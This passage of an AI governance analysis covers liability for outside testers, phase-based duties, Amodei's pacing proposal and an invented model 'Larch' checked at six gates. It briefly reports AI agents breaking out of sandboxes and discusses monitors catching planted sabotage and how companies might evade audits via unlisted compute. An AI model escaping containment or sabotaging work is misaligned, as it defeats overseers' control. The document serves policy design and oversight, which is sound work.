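Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, or that the victim's own poor security contributed to the damage.

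Recovering losses may be harder than proving fault, because American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases when nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Much of the cost of a break-in is purely financial, including staff time, outside investigators and lost business.

A contract between a developer and a tester affects which of them pays for harm, but it does not bind the victim. Suppose a break-in costs the victim $2 million, and a California court holds the tester 60% responsible and the developer 40%. The victim can generally collect the whole financial loss from either company. If the developer pays, it can seek $1.2 million from the tester, which may be a small firm without the money. Developers therefore have a financial reason to check a tester's isolation and insurance before handing over a model.

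European product law offers a company like Hugging Face little help. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and compensates individuals, not businesses. It would also not cover a research model that nobody sells.

### Duties and gaps by phase

| Phase | Company frameworks | California and New York | EU Act and code | Main gap |
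|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI: theft protection at High, safeguards or a halt at Critical. Anthropic: delay if conditions about rivals hold. Google DeepMind: security for weights | A published plan for protecting unreleased weights | Notice to the Commission. Code: tests at chosen points | Few clear legal grounds for stopping a run |
| Capability tests and red-teaming | Detailed rules on thoroughness, few on containment | An account of how the developer uses outside evaluators | Exempt before sale, except in real-world conditions. Code: evaluations before sale | Almost nothing binds an outside tester |
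| Internal use | OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for large-scale use at High hacking ability. Anthropic: analysis within 30 days. Google DeepMind: safety case for advanced research ability | A published plan and summaries to the state, normally every three months | Possibly exempt if purely internal | Reports can arrive after the riskiest weeks |
| Release | Misuse safeguards, risk analysis or a safety case | A transparency report | A full risk assessment and a report to the Commission's AI Office | The developer judges its own safeguards |
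| Use after release | New assessments when abilities or conditions change | Incident reports in 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Incident reports in 2 to 15 days under the code | State laws miss most harm short of injury or catastrophe |

The duties listed for New York start in January 2027. The incident deadlines can also apply in earlier phases, because an incident during training or internal use may meet the same definitions.

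The table understates the gap for outside testers. California's law applies to companies that have trained or begun training a frontier model, and the EU's model duties apply to providers. Irregular, which tests such models for other companies, is normally neither, and AISI is a government body outside the EU. These laws did not require either of them to check its sandbox, watch its runs live or tell other testers about an escape. Any such duties had to come from contracts or the testers' own policies, and in Irregular's case the parties had not fully agreed on procedures.

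Developers have begun to fill the gap themselves. On 7 August OpenAI committed to giving its testing partners "recommended security controls" for riskier work, but a tester can ignore a recommendation and still receive the model. Anthropic went further by making its own containment rules mandatory for outside cyber tests.

A developer can also bring the testers to its own machines. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire whose protocols include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI directly controls the environment's isolation, so a misunderstanding between two companies is less likely to leave a connection open. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the testers depend on the security of the developer they are reviewing. That security has failed before, when OpenAI's agents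 broke out of its systems in July.

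## Writing a policy that tells the phases apart

Anyone drafting a new policy, for a company or a legislature, first has to decide which event triggers a duty. Existing rules use different events, such as a sale in Europe or a company's own finding about its model, and much can happen before any of them.

### What starts a duty

A date is the easiest trigger to check. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal, calls for a risk report at least every six months. But a whole period of internal use can fall between two of these reports, as it can between California's quarterly summaries, so a date works best as a backstop to other triggers.

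The amount of computing used in training is also easy to check, and a developer can estimate it before the run starts. But it doesn't reflect what people later connect to the model, and any threshold will treat two nearly identical models differently if they fall on either side of it. LawAI, a legal research group, compares this with setting a speed limit at 65 miles an hour instead of 66, but still considers thresholds useful and necessary. Training compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers a policy covers, but a poor way to decide when they must act.

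A capability threshold follows the danger more closely, but a model can cross it between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safety margin for this reason. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 50% on a hacking test, the model gains up to four points a week in training, and the developer tests it every four weeks. The model could gain 16 points between tests, so the duty should start at 34%. The margin needs to be wider if the testers may have missed some of the model's ability.

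A duty can also start when someone gives the model a new affordance, such as internet access, production passwords or permission to change training code. This covers changes after release, when the weights may stay the same. The list of affordances that trigger a duty has to be short, because engineers change permissions often. Growth in the number of users is another useful trigger, and a policy might require a new decision at 20, 2,000 and a million users.

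A good policy can use the amount of training to determine who is covered, then impose a duty at the first new capability, affordance or group of users on the list. Anthropic proposes part of this approach, asking for a new system card both at release and when the developer adds a major new capability.

### Who decides, and who can stop the work

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median company scored 0% for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. These grades measure only what companies have written down. Some may do better in practice, but an engineer who sees an alarm at night can't rely on an unwritten understanding with a manager who can't be reached.

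Drafters can copy much of what they need from other companies. The median company scored 20% on governance, while a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would score 75%.

Stopping should be easier than restarting. Anyone on duty should be able to order a stop, while a restart should require approval from someone senior who is not responsible for the launch date.

Proposals differ most on whether an outsider can block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan, in which the evaluator could not block one, with Anthropic's, in which the government could block or reverse one, much as aviation regulators can. A government can make such a decision over several weeks, but it can't stop a test the same day it goes wrong, so the company needs its own emergency stop even if a regulator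 makes the final decision on release.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators take serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight fails to resolve them. A deadline at each step, such as two days for the responsible executive and a week for the board, would help settle a concern before launch.

### Lifting safeguards for a test

Testers need to remove safeguards, so a policy needs an exemption that allows this. The exemption should name the safeguard, the copy of the model, the people who may use it and the date the exemption expires. Someone outside the testing team should approve the exemption.

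The policy should also specify a replacement for any safeguard that is removed, such as a sealed network and a live monitor in place of classifiers, or, for a helpful-only model, access limited to a short list of users whose activity is logged. The same conditions should apply to outside testers.

A vague exemption for testing is easy to abuse. A company could give 2,000 engineers a helpful-only model and call their daily work an evaluation for a year. It could also launch a product to a million customers as a "beta test". An auditor can often recognise relabelled use because nobody wrote down what the test was meant to find out, and because the results go straight into products. A policy can make relabelling less attractive by limiting an exemption to, say, 50 people and 30 days. It can also keep code and data produced under the exemption out of production systems and out of the training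 of later models, except to improve safeguards.

An exemption can also be too narrow. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that if bad behaviour can block a model's deployment, companies have a reason to avoid tests where the model might behave badly, including hacking tests. Making those tests compulsory would stop companies from skipping them. Lighter penalties for incidents that a tester contains and reports promptly would also help.

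### What to report, and to whom

A regulator needs the full test results before the developer acts on them, but a summary is usually enough for the public. Victims and other testers need a warning on the day of an incident. The developer should also report how often it used the testing exemption, for how many people and for how long, because those numbers will rise if it relabels ordinary work as testing.

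Someone independent has to check developers' reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for at least one qualified outside evaluator to publish a review of each frontier developer's evaluations and risk reports. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois measure, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance each year. A yearly audit comes too late to prevent harm from a model already in use, but it can establish whether the company kept its promises.

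The policy will change, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Publishing every change with a reason would let outsiders tell whether it fixes a flaw in the policy or weakens a commitment.

### Rules by phase or one standard throughout

Separate rules for each phase fit the actual danger. A public launch needs protection against millions of hostile users because it can't rely on restricted access, as a sealed test with 12 people can. Separate rules also let staff study versions of a model that the company could never safely sell.

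However, phases overlap. On a single day, a company may be training a model, using last week's checkpoint to write code and sharing another copy with testers. The company also decides which phase to say a model is in, and will be tempted to pick the one with the fewest duties. Applying one standard to every phase would remove that choice. METR supports part of this idea with a comparison to dangerous pathogens, which researchers must secure long before anyone puts the work to use.

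A single standard for every phase is sensible for securing weights, keeping logs and reporting incidents, but it works badly for safeguards. Rules written for public release would stop anyone from testing a model with its classifiers off, and a rule that allowed this in every phase would also let the public use the model without classifiers.

A third option is to regulate what the model can reach and which safeguards are on, regardless of what the phase is called. For example, a rule might allow a model above the hacking threshold to run without classifiers only if the network blocks all outside traffic and a monitor can stop the run. Such a rule would apply to both agents in training and agents under test, and OpenAI had trouble with both in 2026.

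Compliance is hard to check. An inspector has to test the isolation from inside, because the written configuration may be wrong. The inspector also needs a complete list of machines. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any rule by doing forbidden work on computers that auditors don't effectively monitor. Suppose 20 of a company's 10,000 workloads break a rule. An auditor who inspects 1,000 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. If all 20 run in a data centre missing from the list, the auditor can't find any of them.

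Phase rules have the same weakness, and the auditor also has to work out what each run is for, which is often not recorded the way permissions and network traffic are. Rules tied to affordances and safeguards therefore seem the best core for a policy, with one standard for weights, logs and incidents. Phases are still useful as gates, because people have to make a decision when they start a training run or launch a product.

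### Amodei's proposal of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law that combines these approaches. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes its main provisions. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. It would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

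Amodei also wants to limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule restricts an affordance, since the model could still write software for customers during the wait.

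The policy's effect depends on how it defines "significantly greater". If the threshold is ten points on some test, a company could produce three models in a row, each four points better than the last, and never have to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would prevent this.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security work. Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by then. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

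The proposed law would let states set stricter rules in most areas. Complying with it would not protect a company from being sued, as passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show. A company harmed by someone else's test could therefore still seek compensation.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, according to an Axios report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He was accusing a leading company of seeking rules that hold back its competitors. In August, Sacks had objected that an earlier testing plan from Amodei would create long queues for approval, handicap the United States against China and concentrate a powerful technology in too few hands. A commentator in Fortune (2026) replied that San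 Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they are heavily regulated.

The restaurant comparison is only partly fair, because restaurants don't race each other to a frontier. Sacks has a point about fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a smaller budget. If testing and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $200 million one. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares most small firms, but a challenger would face the cost just as it caught up. The waiting period, by contrast, would most slow the companies with the strongest new models.

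The political scientist Dave Karpf also doubts that Amodei's concerns and commercial interests can be aligned, but wants more government involvement as a result. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay by pointing out that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. The November proposal partly meets that objection by giving the government power to block a model, but Anthropic's voluntary steps have no such backing. Congress has largely stalled on AI legislation, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January.

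Westover raises a different worry about capture. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure may accept weak arguments, and companies would then carry on dangerously with official approval. Westover prefers fixed limits, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research. A fixed limit needs less judgement and is harder to relax for a favoured company, but it delays harmless and dangerous models alike and would do nothing about a leaking sandbox.

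Lifland and Westover both write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland supports most of the plan but considers it too weak. In the group's model, waiting 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

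*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power would gain about a year. These figures come from one group and are very uncertain. Still, limiting research itself plausibly slows progress more than postponing one training run does.

A longer delay raises more concern about competition with China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage depends partly on export controls, which could fail. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

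### One invented model at six gates

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing AI development would mean in practice. Gates are easier to judge with a specific model in mind, so this section uses an invented one called Larch, and every figure below is illustrative. The policy treats a score above 50% on a hacking test as dangerous and starts extra duties at 34%, the threshold calculated earlier. The company's head of risk decides at the first four gates, and a regulator can overrule the company at the last two.

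| Gate | Test result | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Larch scores 36% on the hacking test | Continue, with weekly tests and tighter isolation | It could pass 50% before the next four-weekly test |
| Capability test without safeguards | No escapes in 300 attempts from inside the sandbox | Allow 12 named testers for 14 days | The true escape rate is probably below 1%, and a live monitor can end a run |
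| Internal use by 2,000 staff | The monitor catches 41 of 50 planted sabotage attempts | Hold Larch back | 82% is below the required 90% |
| Work on the next model | Larch scores 58%, against 44% for the last model that completed a wait | Wait 60 days from the end of training, except for safety work | The 14-point gain is over the policy's ten-point line |
| General release | Four of 2,000 known attacks get past the safeguards | Release on the company's own servers, in stages | 0.2% is within the policy's 0.5% limit, and the company can withdraw Larch |
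| Open weights | Larch scores 71% after fine-tuning for harm | Refuse | The score is far above 50%, and nobody could recall the copies |

At the third gate, the company limits Larch to 20 employees, without production passwords, and spends four weeks repairing the monitor. Someone outside the repair team then writes 100 new sabotage attempts, so that the monitor can't pass just by recognising the old ones. The monitor catches 98. Its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 93%, which still meets the requirement, so the company gives Larch to all 2,000 employees. If the monitor had caught 46 of the original 50 attempts, or 92%, the head of risk should still have asked for more attempts, because the true rate could have been as low as 81%.

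Under the fourth decision, those employees can still use Larch to write customer software and look for security flaws during the 60 days, but they may not use it to change the training code or design experiments for the next model. An auditor can check the code permissions in the access records. Experiment design is harder to check, because an employee could ask Larch for a design and type it in by hand.

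The company can keep Larch on its own servers and still give outside researchers open weights by publishing its smaller model, which scores 31% after the same hostile fine-tuning.
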